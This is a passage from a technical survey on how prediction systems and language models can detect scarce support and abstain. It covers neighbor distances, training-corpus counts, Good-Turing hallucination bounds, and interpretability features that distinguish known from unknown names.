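A second test used 245 short statements that the models had to judge true or false. With Phi-3.5, the system answered 12% of them, about 29, and made no mistakes, but every statement it answered was true. Twenty-nine correct answers in a row are also still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. With Mixtral, the search on the calibration cases found no threshold that met the 95% requirement, so the system declined every statement. An operator at least learns from this that the model or the data is not good enough for the target.

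An operator can add newly labelled cases to the stored set without retraining the model. This changes q and d but not the predicted label, so the valuation site could begin to answer for windmills as it sells more of them. The method needs access to the model's internal activations, which many commercial providers hide. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (Schmaltz, 2025) suggests computing a substitute from whatever output the provider does return.

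### Neighbors that improve confidence

A system can also use neighbors to improve its confidence score without measuring scarcity. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, do this for models that caption images. A simple way to check a caption is to embed it and the image with a separate model and measure their similarity, but this measure is noisy. Sarkar and colleagues instead retrieve the stored images nearest to the new one, average the embeddings of their captions, and score the proposed caption by its similarity to that average. They then compare this score with those of altered captions in which other nouns replace the original ones. A caption passes if it fits clearly better than its altered versions.

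This lowered selective risk, averaged over all answer rates, from 13.6% to 10.9% for photographs of everyday scenes and from 16.9% to 11.4% for naming pet breeds. Both results used a general store of about 15 million image-caption pairs.

The gains depended on what was in the store. With only pictures of flowers in the store, the risk for pet images rose to 22.8%, which was worse than with no store. For chest X-rays, the 15 million general images lowered the risk only from 26.4% to 25.2%, whereas a store of X-rays lowered it to 13.7%.

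The averaging step hides such a mismatch because it divides each neighbor's similarity by the total. The weights therefore always add up to 1, whether the neighbors are near-duplicates of the query or just the least dissimilar flowers. An obvious safeguard would be to keep the undivided similarities and abstain when they are all low. Without a safeguard, the method is least reliable when comparable cases are scarce, which is when a scarcity trigger is meant to apply.

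### Dependence on the representation

All these scores depend on how the system measures its cases. Suppose the site's records contain about 20 sales for every square meter of floor area around 60 m², and about 3 for every square meter around 400 m². If comparable means within 5 m², the smaller home has about 200 comparable sales and the larger one has about 30. If comparable means within 5%, both have about 120. If the site requires at least 50 comparable sales, it declines to answer for the larger home under the first definition but answers under the second.

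Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh raised this objection against using density to detect anomalies. Li and colleagues make the same point and add that a ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because a change of scale affects both equally. But computing the ratio requires the density of the unusual cases as well as the usual ones, and the original difficulty is that unusual cases are scarce.

Some scores are unaffected by certain changes of scale. Mahalanobis distance stays the same when floor area is converted from square meters to square feet, because the covariance matrix changes with the units, but it does not stay the same after a switch to percentages. Schmaltz's d compares the query's distance with other distances, so doubling every distance has no effect. Stretching only one feature can still change which cases are nearest.

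A better reply is that a representation can be right or wrong for a given purpose. Comparable cases have to be evidence about the present one, so cases that are close together should have similar outcomes. If a home that is 5% larger usually sells for about 5% more, whatever its size, then percentages are the natural scale for floor area. The site can check whether this pattern holds in past sales. The check is weakest where there are few sales, so the choice of scale for windmills still depends partly on judgment.

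A more accurate density estimate is not necessarily more useful. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian cloud to each class in an image model's embeddings, then gradually replaced the fitted shapes with plain spheres. As the shapes became more spherical, they described the training data less accurately but detected unfamiliar images better.

### Distances in many dimensions

Distances also become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. One image model that Shin and Kim tested has embeddings of 768 numbers. If those numbers were independent and normally distributed, two random cases would be about 39 units apart, give or take one. For a typical query, the nearest of 10,000 stored cases would be less than 10% closer than the average case. In two dimensions, the nearest case would be at roughly a hundredth of the average distance.

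More data would hardly help in high dimensions. When cases are spread evenly, the distance to the k-th nearest neighbor shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/D), where n is the number of records and D the number of dimensions. Multiplying the number of records by 100 therefore cuts this distance by 90% in two dimensions but by less than 5% in a hundred. A score that changes so little with that much more evidence would be useless as a measure of support.

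Real embeddings suffer less from this problem because their numbers are far from independent and most of the variation lies in far fewer directions. Schmaltz argues that a network trained for the task learns distances that group cases effectively despite the many dimensions. The results on film reviews support this, since runs of more than fifty matching neighbors would be rare if nearness were uninformative.

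But a network learns the directions that matter for usual cases. Li and colleagues measured how well Mahalanobis distance separates familiar from unfamiliar images using AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they kept only the 32 to 256 most useful directions, the AUROC rose by over ten percentage points on average. They had to use the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others. A site could identify the features that reveal windmills if it already had windmills to learn from, but those features might not reveal houseboats.

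### Unusual inputs and unsupported answers

Li and colleagues object more broadly to detecting unfamiliar inputs with a classifier trained only on familiar ones. Training a network to tell cars from trucks need not teach it the features that distinguish both from dogs, so its representation of a dog may resemble that of a truck. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance.

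Larger models reduce this problem slowly. Li and colleagues looked for the limit of any distance method by training a classifier directly on the embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a deployed system could not do. Even with the largest model they tested, the classifier fell more than five percentage points short of perfect separation on a hard collection.

Confidence is no better at showing where an input came from. It is often low for ordinary photographs that show several objects and high for strange photographs. With thresholds set to accept 95% of the familiar images, the common confidence scores also accepted over 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

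Bayesian methods, which try to measure the uncertainty in a model's parameters, got worse at detecting unfamiliar cases as the amount of familiar data grew. This makes sense, because a pricing formula based on a million terrace sales will have very little uncertainty in its parameters, and that uncertainty will be just as low when a site uses the formula to price a windmill.

One possible answer is that a scarcity trigger doesn't need to identify where an input came from. The site valued the houseboat correctly, so flagging it as unfamiliar would have prevented no error. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) make a similar point in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Many researchers say they want to catch a classifier's mistakes, but test whether their method recognizes inputs from another dataset. Such a test rewards a method for rejecting unusual inputs that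 the classifier gets right and for accepting ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

This reply works for easy inputs that are far from the training data, but not for the dogs. They have many near neighbors among the cats, so every neighbor count is high even though every answer is wrong. The same would happen to the windmill if the site recorded only bedrooms and postcode, because the inputs would leave out the difference that matters, as with Professor Glotz's broken leg.

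### Catching errors

For reducing errors, the practical question is whether distance finds them better than plain confidence does. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) made confidence the standard point of comparison, and it has been hard to beat. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with entropy, with repeated runs of partly disabled networks, and with networks trained to predict their own mistakes. They used corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes, and entirely new classes. Plain confidence performed best overall.

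*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) tested methods that included scores based on a network's intermediate layers, and found that methods known to be better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs were not necessarily better at detecting errors on familiar kinds of images.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared distance and confidence as ways to detect errors by a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The network misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. Confidence separated these errors from the correct answers with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for distance to the average embedding of the predicted class. Combining distance with confidence and entropy gave 0.881, so adding distance made the score worse.

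Gogulapati also set thresholds that guaranteed an error rate below 5%, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv did. With 1,000 calibration images, entropy allowed the network to answer 84.8% of the test images, compared with 80.6% for the combination that included distance. With 250 calibration images, no threshold on distance met the guarantee. Because the calculation allowed for 315 possible rules, a rule needed at least 171 accepted images without an error, and more if there were any errors. A score that leaves even a few errors among the images it ranks as safest can't pass the test. The experiment was small, with one network, one dataset, no change in the type of image and a very simple distance, but the gap between entropy and distance was wide.

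Shin and Kim note that Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores are worse than plain confidence at finding errors. They argue that this is because these distances mostly measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, which confidence already reflects. In their experiments, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all classes raised the AUROC of a distance score by 5.6 percentage points when they used the score alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with confidence.

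Their own method uses only the part of the embedding that the model's confidence doesn't reflect. It removes the 512 directions in which the correctly classified training images vary most, then measures the distance to the 100th nearest neighbor in the remaining directions. It converts this distance and the model's confidence into percentiles among correctly classified validation images, s_r and s_m respectively. The final score is w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, with w chosen on validation data.

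This score matched or beat confidence alone in 382 of 385 combinations of a network and a changed set of images. Most gains were small. For two versions of the same network, the AUROC rose by 0.42 percentage points in the version whose confidence was weaker to begin with and by 0.08 in the other. The largest gains came from real changes, such as photographs of objects in odd positions or drawings in place of photographs, and from networks whose confidence was poor.

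Like Heng and Soh's results, this suggests that distance is at best a modest addition to confidence, and more useful when the inputs have changed. But averages over thousands of test images understate how much distance can help with rare cases, because errors in a small group barely affect the overall rate. Someone who has promised reliable valuations for every kind of home should look at the error rate among homes with few comparable homes in the data, and these benchmarks mostly don't report the equivalent rate for images.

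### Few records, much knowledge

A language model has usually learned from a great deal of text besides the records in front of it, so it may know a lot even when there are few stored cases. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, tested this with three sets of patient records, used to predict death from sepsis within 30 days, the spread of stomach cancer to the lymph nodes, and which of two types of leukemia a patient had. All three datasets appeared after the language models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them.

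GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 made predictions for 400 patients using the records of 10, 20 or 50 others in the prompt. Conventional methods, including two recent ones designed for tables of data, were trained on the same records. On average, the language models did better than the conventional methods when there were fewer than 50 records. With 10, they ranked new patients about as well as the conventional methods did with 50.

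Bigan and Dufour then removed the context by replacing names such as "creatinine" with codes, rescaling the values and turning the outcomes into 0 and 1. The statistical patterns remained, but the language models' lead disappeared. That lead had evidently come from what the models had learned about medicine before they were given any of these patients' data.

A scarcity score computed from ten stored patients would be high for nearly everyone, and a trigger based on it would discard predictions that were often good. The language models' raw probabilities would not have been a safe guide either, because they clustered near 0 and 1 and were badly calibrated. After Bigan and Dufour recalibrated them on the few available patients, they were about as accurate as the best conventional methods. Bigan and Dufour both work for TinyPred, which works on prediction from small datasets. Newer language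 models may also behave differently. Because a language model also draws on its training text, distance to the local records measures only part of the support for its predictions.

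## Counting support in a language model's training text

Most of a language model's support comes from its training text, which can run to trillions of words. If that text is open and searchable, a program can count how often the text covers the subject of a question. Unlike distance scores, a count doesn't depend on an embedding, but someone still has to decide which passages are relevant.

### Documents that link a question to its answer

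Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, made such counts for trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found these documents by entity linking, in which software matches each name in a text to a database entry for a person, place or thing, so "Alighieri" also counts as Dante. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

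Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents in the training text. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000.

To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues measured human accuracy on a similar set of questions. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also sampled 100 questions from each of several ranges of document count, deleted every relevant document from a training corpus, and trained a new model on the remaining 70% or so. For questions that originally had many relevant documents, the new model did much worse than one trained on the full corpus, but both did badly when there had been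 few. Removing the relevant documents was probably the main cause of the drop, although the new model also had 30% less training, which made it slightly worse in general.

The counts were rough. When the researchers checked 300 of the documents by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. They also discarded questions with a count of zero, because the zeros were probably linking errors. The study therefore provides no evidence about questions with no support, which matter most for a scarcity trigger.

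The count is also hard to use in practice because it requires the correct answer, which a working system doesn't have. Counting documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, also tracked accuracy overall, but not among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents. A system can partly make up for not having the correct answer by answering first and then counting the documents that link the question to its own answer.

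Later work finds that frequency still matters, though for a different reason. Models have more trouble recalling rare facts, even ones they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave each model the original passage up to the missing name, and GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models could complete 95% to 98% of the facts. When asked plain questions about the facts it could complete, Gemini-3-Pro recalled 85% of those from the most-viewed fifth of pages but only 63% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Letting it reason before answering raised recall by 20 points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones.

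Page views are only a proxy for frequency in the training text. Still, when a fact has a low count, a current model seems more likely to have trouble recalling it than to have never learned it. If so, giving the model more time to reason is an easier first step than calling a person. Recall also remains incomplete when a rare fact has several valid answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), the best open-weight model gave every valid answer for only 52% of questions.

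### Searching trillions of words

Entity linking covers only the names in its database. *Infini-gram* (2024) made it practical to count any string of words. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a program can find the first and last by repeatedly halving the list, then get the count from the distance between them. For 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), finding each end takes about 43 halvings. The index needs seven bytes per token, but it can stay on disk, and searching it doesn't require a graphics processor.

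Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, used this index to decide when a language model should look something up. They mainly studied OLMo-2, a family of models whose 4 trillion tokens of training text are public. Their system has two triggers:

- Before the model answers, the system counts how often each name in the question occurs in the training text. If the average is below 1,000, it searches Wikipedia with the question and gives the model the results.
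- After each sentence, a small model extracts the claims, each consisting of two names and a relation. If two names never occur together within 1,000 tokens, the system searches for the first name and the relation, and the model rewrites the sentence.

For one question, the model had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The film's title is rare, so the first trigger fired, and the model used the search results to identify the right director, Xawery Żuławski. The model then named his mother as "Anna Żuławski". Those two names never occur together in the training text, so the second trigger fired, and a search for "Xawery Żuławski mother" produced the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

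Min and colleagues compared the system with methods that always search, search once, or search when the model's internal signals suggest uncertainty. The table shows the percentage of answers that match the reference answer word for word (exact match) on two sets of questions that require combining facts.

| OLMo-2 model | Question set | No search | Best rival | QuCo-RAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
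| 7 billion parameters | 2WikiMultihopQA | 20.1 | 25.3 | 32.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | HotpotQA | 22.6 | 29.7 | 35.3 |
| 13 billion parameters | 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.5 | 29.7 | 41.7 |
| 13 billion parameters | HotpotQA | 24.4 | 29.7 | 35.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.3 | 37.4 | 46.8 |
| 32 billion parameters | HotpotQA | 22.0 | 30.8 | 41.6 |

QuCo-RAG beat the best rival method by 5 to 12 points. Some of this gain probably comes from better search queries, since two of the rivals searched for the wrong director's name in the example above, but the counts also seem to help. With only the first trigger, the smallest model scored 27.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA while searching for about three quarters of the questions, compared with 23.7 when it searched once for every question. On questions whose names never appeared in the training text, QuCo-RAG got 23% right, while two methods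 based on the model's own uncertainty got 11% and 12%, no better than the model without search.

### If the trigger called a person

Both triggers call a search engine, and the model still answers every question, so the experiments don't measure an answer rate or selective risk. Min and colleagues suggest that a system could decline to answer when the training text contains no support, but they didn't test this.

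An unnecessary search takes little time, so Min and colleagues reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid a few false answers. This corresponds to a penalty c close to zero in Chow's rule. The trigger would need to be much more selective if it called a surveyor who costs a fifth as much as a wrong valuation.

The first trigger isn't selective enough. In 2WikiMultihopQA, about 750 of 1,000 questions had an average name count below 1,000, so the trigger would send three quarters of the questions to a person. Without search, the smallest model got about 18% of these right and 25% of the rest, so it would still get three quarters of its remaining questions wrong. The questions are hard and the model is small, but the count barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

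*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether counts can identify errors. It counted short word sequences from questions and answers in the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama models. On open trivia questions, the question's counts separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The probability the model assigned to its own answer did better on every set of questions. Adding counts to a classifier based on that probability usually helped a little, for example raising its accuracy on one trivia set from 77.3% to 78.1%. Like distance, counts improve only modestly on confidence alone when results are averaged over ordinary questions.

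Counts should be more useful for things that don't exist. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains over 60,000 invented but plausible terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", none of which occurs in a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens. Six widely used open models gave an explanation 33% of the time on average when asked what these meant, and wrongly accepted that the things existed 16% of the time when asked whether they did. A trigger that fires at a count of zero would catch all of these cases, but only because the benchmark includes only terms with a count of zero. It would also stop the model from answering about a real village that the corpus doesn't mention.

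It might be better to let the count trigger a search first, and to call a person only if the search finds nothing relevant. The person can then do what a search engine can't, such as inspect the windmill.

### Estimating how many cases will be new

Counts can also help estimate how often a system will meet something new. Suppose the valuation site has valued 1,000 homes, and 120 kinds of home have come up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate divides 120 by 1,000, which suggests about 12% of future requests will be for a kind of home the site has never valued.

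To see why this works, suppose we remove one of the 1,000 homes at random. The probability that none of the other 999 is of the same kind is 120/1,000, because 120 homes are the only ones of their kind. If the homes arrive in no particular order, the probability that the next home is of a new kind, which statisticians call the missing mass, should be about the same. The estimate's typical error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so with 1,000 homes it may be off by a few percentage points.

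This estimate is useful for planning. If the site's operators expect 500 requests next month and want a surveyor to handle every new kind of home, they should arrange about 60 visits. But the estimate assumes that future requests come from the same source as past ones, and it depends on how finely the site divides homes into kinds. It is 100% if every home counts as its own kind, since all 1,000 have then come up once, and zero if the only kinds are "house" and "flat". The reference class problem therefore affects this figure as much as it affects a count for one home.

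### A lower limit on false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses the Good-Turing estimate to show that some language models must produce falsehoods. Its argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that nobody could work out from other facts.

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of the birthday statements in new text from the same source will be about people whose birthdays are not in the training text. A calibrated model matches the statistics of its source, so about 20% of the birthday statements it generates should also be about such people. But the model has no basis for choosing the right date, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

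Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended this to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N. W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model and the true distribution give to the answers the model rates as likely.

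For birthdays, W is 364, so if s is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. If N is only 10,000, the third term alone is 0.90 and the formula gives no useful limit. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate hardly exceeds s when N is large, so no one could raise the lower limit by much.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found in simulations that a model's rate of false statements rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen only once in training. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its rate of false statements.

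A model can avoid falsehoods despite the limit. One that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that looks up answers in a reliable database and declines everything else. The limit doesn't rule out such models because they are badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, so δ is large. Kalai and colleagues therefore apply the limit to base models, which have learned to imitate text but haven't been trained further to change how they respond. The limit also wouldn't rule out errorless answers from a model with a scarcity trigger that made it abstain on every fact missing from its training text, but that model would answer fewer questions.

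Under assumptions similar to Kalai and Vempala's, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that a model will very probably produce falsehoods if it gives any substantial probability to statements outside its training text. They also proved that a larger training text alone doesn't prevent this.

The 18% applies to a whole population of birthday questions, and the chance of a wrong answer to any one of them can be very different. If a person's birthday appears in the training text hundreds of times, the model will almost certainly get it right, but if it never appears, a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A developer can conclude from the limit that a base model needs some way to withhold answers, but a trigger needs a count for the particular question to determine when to withhold one.

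### Where counts mislead

A model's answer can depend on which name a question uses for the same person or thing. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* by changing only the name in a question. Pythia-12B, an older open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when asked about him under his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test, 24% of such question pairs had one right answer and one wrong one. Across the models whose training text they could search, accuracy was correlated with both how often that name appeared and how often the person appeared under any name. Counting only "Jack Back" would therefore understate the model's support, while counting every mention of Guetta would overstate how easily the model can use it. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their exact search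 has this problem with pairs such as "NYC" and "New York City".

Two names can also occur together without the claimed relation, as when a document names a film's producer and the model calls that person its director. Min and colleagues examined 385 false sentences from questions that their system had answered wrongly. The second trigger had caught about half. In roughly six out of ten of the sentences it missed, the two names occurred together in the training text but the model had the relation wrong. Searching for the names and the relation as one exact phrase raised the share caught to about 80% but increased the number of searches by 39% to 51%. The sample included only wrongly answered questions, so it doesn't show how often the trigger fires on true sentences, which anyone planning to use it to call a person would need to know.

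Counts are least informative for answers that a model reaches by reasoning. A model can correctly state that 572 is less than 120,523 even if no training document contains that comparison. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that every discovery is by definition missing from the training text. They mention that frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials. A trigger based on past occurrences would have flagged that result as unsupported.

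Their experiments also complicate the idea that facts seen once are harmful. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and varied the share of training facts that appeared only once. Models trained with a higher share made more correct discoveries, because such training leads a model to give more probability to statements it hasn't seen, and a fair number of these are true when the subject has some structure. If half of the plausible candidates are true, the model will produce on average one discovery for each falsehood among them. Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is reasonable for birthdays but not for chemistry.

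Reasoning can also go wrong when counts are high. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that asks whether a certain physicist is Einstein or Fermi and says that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer Einstein, because so much text links Einstein with relativity. In the paper's tests of recent models on 2,925 questions about similar scientists, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%. Models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Einstein and Fermi are both famous, so a trigger based on how often their names appear would not fire.

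Most leading developers don't disclose their training text, so Min and colleagues tried using OLMo-2's open corpus as a stand-in for the training text of other models. Their gains over the best competing method ranged from 2.7 to 14.1 points, and were 8.7 and 5.5 points for GPT-5-chat. This works partly because large collections of web text cover much the same facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that if one corpus had many documents relevant to a trivia question, others usually did too, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

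However, that agreement is only about order, and only for trivia. It doesn't establish that a fact missing from one corpus is missing from another. A hospital's model may have learned from private medical records that no public corpus contains, and a corpus indexed in 2024 can't show whether a newer model was trained on text about an event in 2025. A developer can avoid these problems by counting in its own training text, but outsiders have to use a substitute corpus or look for signs of familiarity in the model's internal activity.

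## Whether a language model can tell from inside that it has seen little

As a language model reads a question, each of its layers turns every word into a long list of numbers, called activations. If activations differ consistently between subjects that were common in training and subjects that were rare, a program could use them to estimate how often a subject appeared, without searching the training text. They could also influence whether the model answers or abstains. There is good evidence of such a difference, at least for names, but many models answer even when their activations indicate that the subject was rare.

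### Estimating frequency from activations

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often the names in simple facts, such as which instrument a musician plays, appeared in a model's training text. The model normally uses many layers of computation to get from its representation of the musician to its answer. For some kinds of fact, a single formula, with one matrix multiplication and one addition, closely approximates this computation for every subject. The researchers tested such formulas by using them to edit one musician's representation so that the model would answer with another's instrument. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, these edits worked over 90% of the time for kinds of fact whose subject and answer appeared together at least about 1,000 times on average in the training text.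 The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, an older open model, and 4,000 for a smaller OLMo.

Merullo and colleagues then trained a program to predict how often an answer such as "The Beatles" occurs in the training text, based on how well the formulas worked and what probability the model assigned to the right answer. Its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. A program fitted to OLMo was this close 65% of the time on GPT-J, compared with 42% when it used only the model's probabilities and accuracy.

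So the model does retain some information about frequency, but this method would make a poor scarcity score. If an estimate of 1,000 may be off by a factor of ten, the true count could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000, and some estimates were much worse. Princess Diana's name occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the program estimated 5,826 from the question of who Prince William's mother is and 131 from the same question about Prince Harry. It also did barely better than guessing the average when it predicted how often the two names in a fact occur together, which is the more useful count for judging whether a model can link a question to its answer. Like Kandpal and colleagues' document counts, the method needs the correct answer.

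### Features for known and unknown names

Names leave a clearer trace, which researchers look for with two main tools. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict something about the input, such as whether a name is real. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. Each feature tends to respond to one recognizable thing.

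Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, so the labels reflect what the model could recall rather than how famous the name is. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active for one group but rarely for the other. The best features worked for all four types of name; one was active for "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another for "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

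These features also affect behavior. Gemma's chat version sometimes declines to answer questions about unknown names. When Ferrando and colleagues artificially strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smallest model declined nearly all of 100 such questions, as well as a question about a well-known player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, it invented details about a player who doesn't exist. Removing the unknown-name feature from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Part of the mechanism seems to be that the later layers that copy facts from the name to the end of the question attend less to the name when the unknown-name feature is strong. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

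The features came from the base model, before Google trained it to chat. Chat training therefore seems to have linked refusals to a signal that already existed.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model didn't recognize the name and declined to answer. A group of "can't answer" features drove this response. They are active by default when a person asks the assistant something. Features for known names and known answers suppress them. "Michael Jordan" activates these suppressing features, so the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the same suppressing features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

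This works much like a scarcity trigger that fires unless the model recognizes the name, and it fails when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a famous paper he did not write. Karpathy's name had apparently weakly activated some of the known-answer features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues turned the known-answer features down far enough, the model declined to answer. The model also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

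The Karpathy error is a reference class problem. The training text probably contains plenty about Karpathy, but the relevant class is text that links him to particular papers. Counting only how often his name appears in the corpus would lead to the same mistake.

The account of Claude 3.5 Haiku is incomplete. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes.

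### Famous, obscure and invented names

The most thorough test of such a signal as a detector used Bielik, a family of Polish language models. For *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) collected 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four domains: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The famous athletes included the footballer Robert Lewandowski, and the invented ones had plausible names like "Roman Lewandowicz". Brzezinka gave four models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, a question about each name that asked for a one-sentence answer, and recorded their activations at the end of the question, before they began to answer.

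Two of the scores needed no training. They rest on the idea that recalling something concentrates activity in a few neurons, whereas guessing spreads it out. If a_i is the activation of neuron i in a layer, its share of the layer's activity is p_i = a_i² / Σ a_j². The first score is Σ p_i², and 1 divided by this sum is the effective number of active neurons. If four neurons have equal shares, the sum is 0.25 and the effective number is four. If one of the four has 97% and the others have 1% each, the sum is 0.94 and the effective number is about one. The second score is the entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i, which rises as activity spreads out.

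The better of these scores separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 for every model in every domain, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A trained probe reached 0.99 to 1.00.

Each model has dozens of layers, so reporting only the best one can make a useless score look good. Brzezinka shuffled the athletes' labels thousands of times and picked the best layer again each time. For the untrained scores, this gave an AUROC above about 0.7 only 5% of the time. Brzezinka also chose the layer using half of the names and tested it on the other half, and the AUROC still averaged 0.93 to 0.97.

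The scores separated famous from obscure athletes just as well (AUROC 0.97 to 1.00), and all of those names are real, which suggests the scores weren't just detecting odd spelling. They also partly separated obscure from invented athletes (0.70 to 0.82), so the form of the invented names probably contributed. A trigger based on these scores would treat an obscure real village and a made-up one much alike. That is acceptable if it refers both to a person, but the person shouldn't take the alert as a sign that the village doesn't exist.

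### Familiarity without reliable facts

Brzezinka also had each model answer every athlete question five times, and had a stronger model grade the answers about famous athletes. A strict standard accepted an athlete only if all five answers were entirely correct. A lenient standard allowed omissions and cut-off sentences, but not invented achievements of any importance.

| Bielik model | Famous vs invented athletes (AUROC) | Famous athletes with five correct answers, strict | The same, lenient |
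| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model's activations separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, but the model couldn't reliably describe any of the famous ones by the strict standard. Small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added a false achievement, such as a world championship for Lewandowski.

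The familiarity scores were little help in finding these errors. Among the famous athletes, the better of the two untrained scores separated those the models got right from those they got wrong with an AUROC of only 0.68 to 0.78 in comparisons with at least eight athletes on each side. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93. With only 42 athletes and a free choice of layer, shuffled labels produced values of about 0.7 or 0.8, so most of these results could be due to chance. The largest model's 0.93 may be a real signal, but it is one result out of eight.

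Ferrando and colleagues looked for a feature that predicts wrong answers in a Gemma chat model, and the best one had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, that feature activates on statements that something is undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

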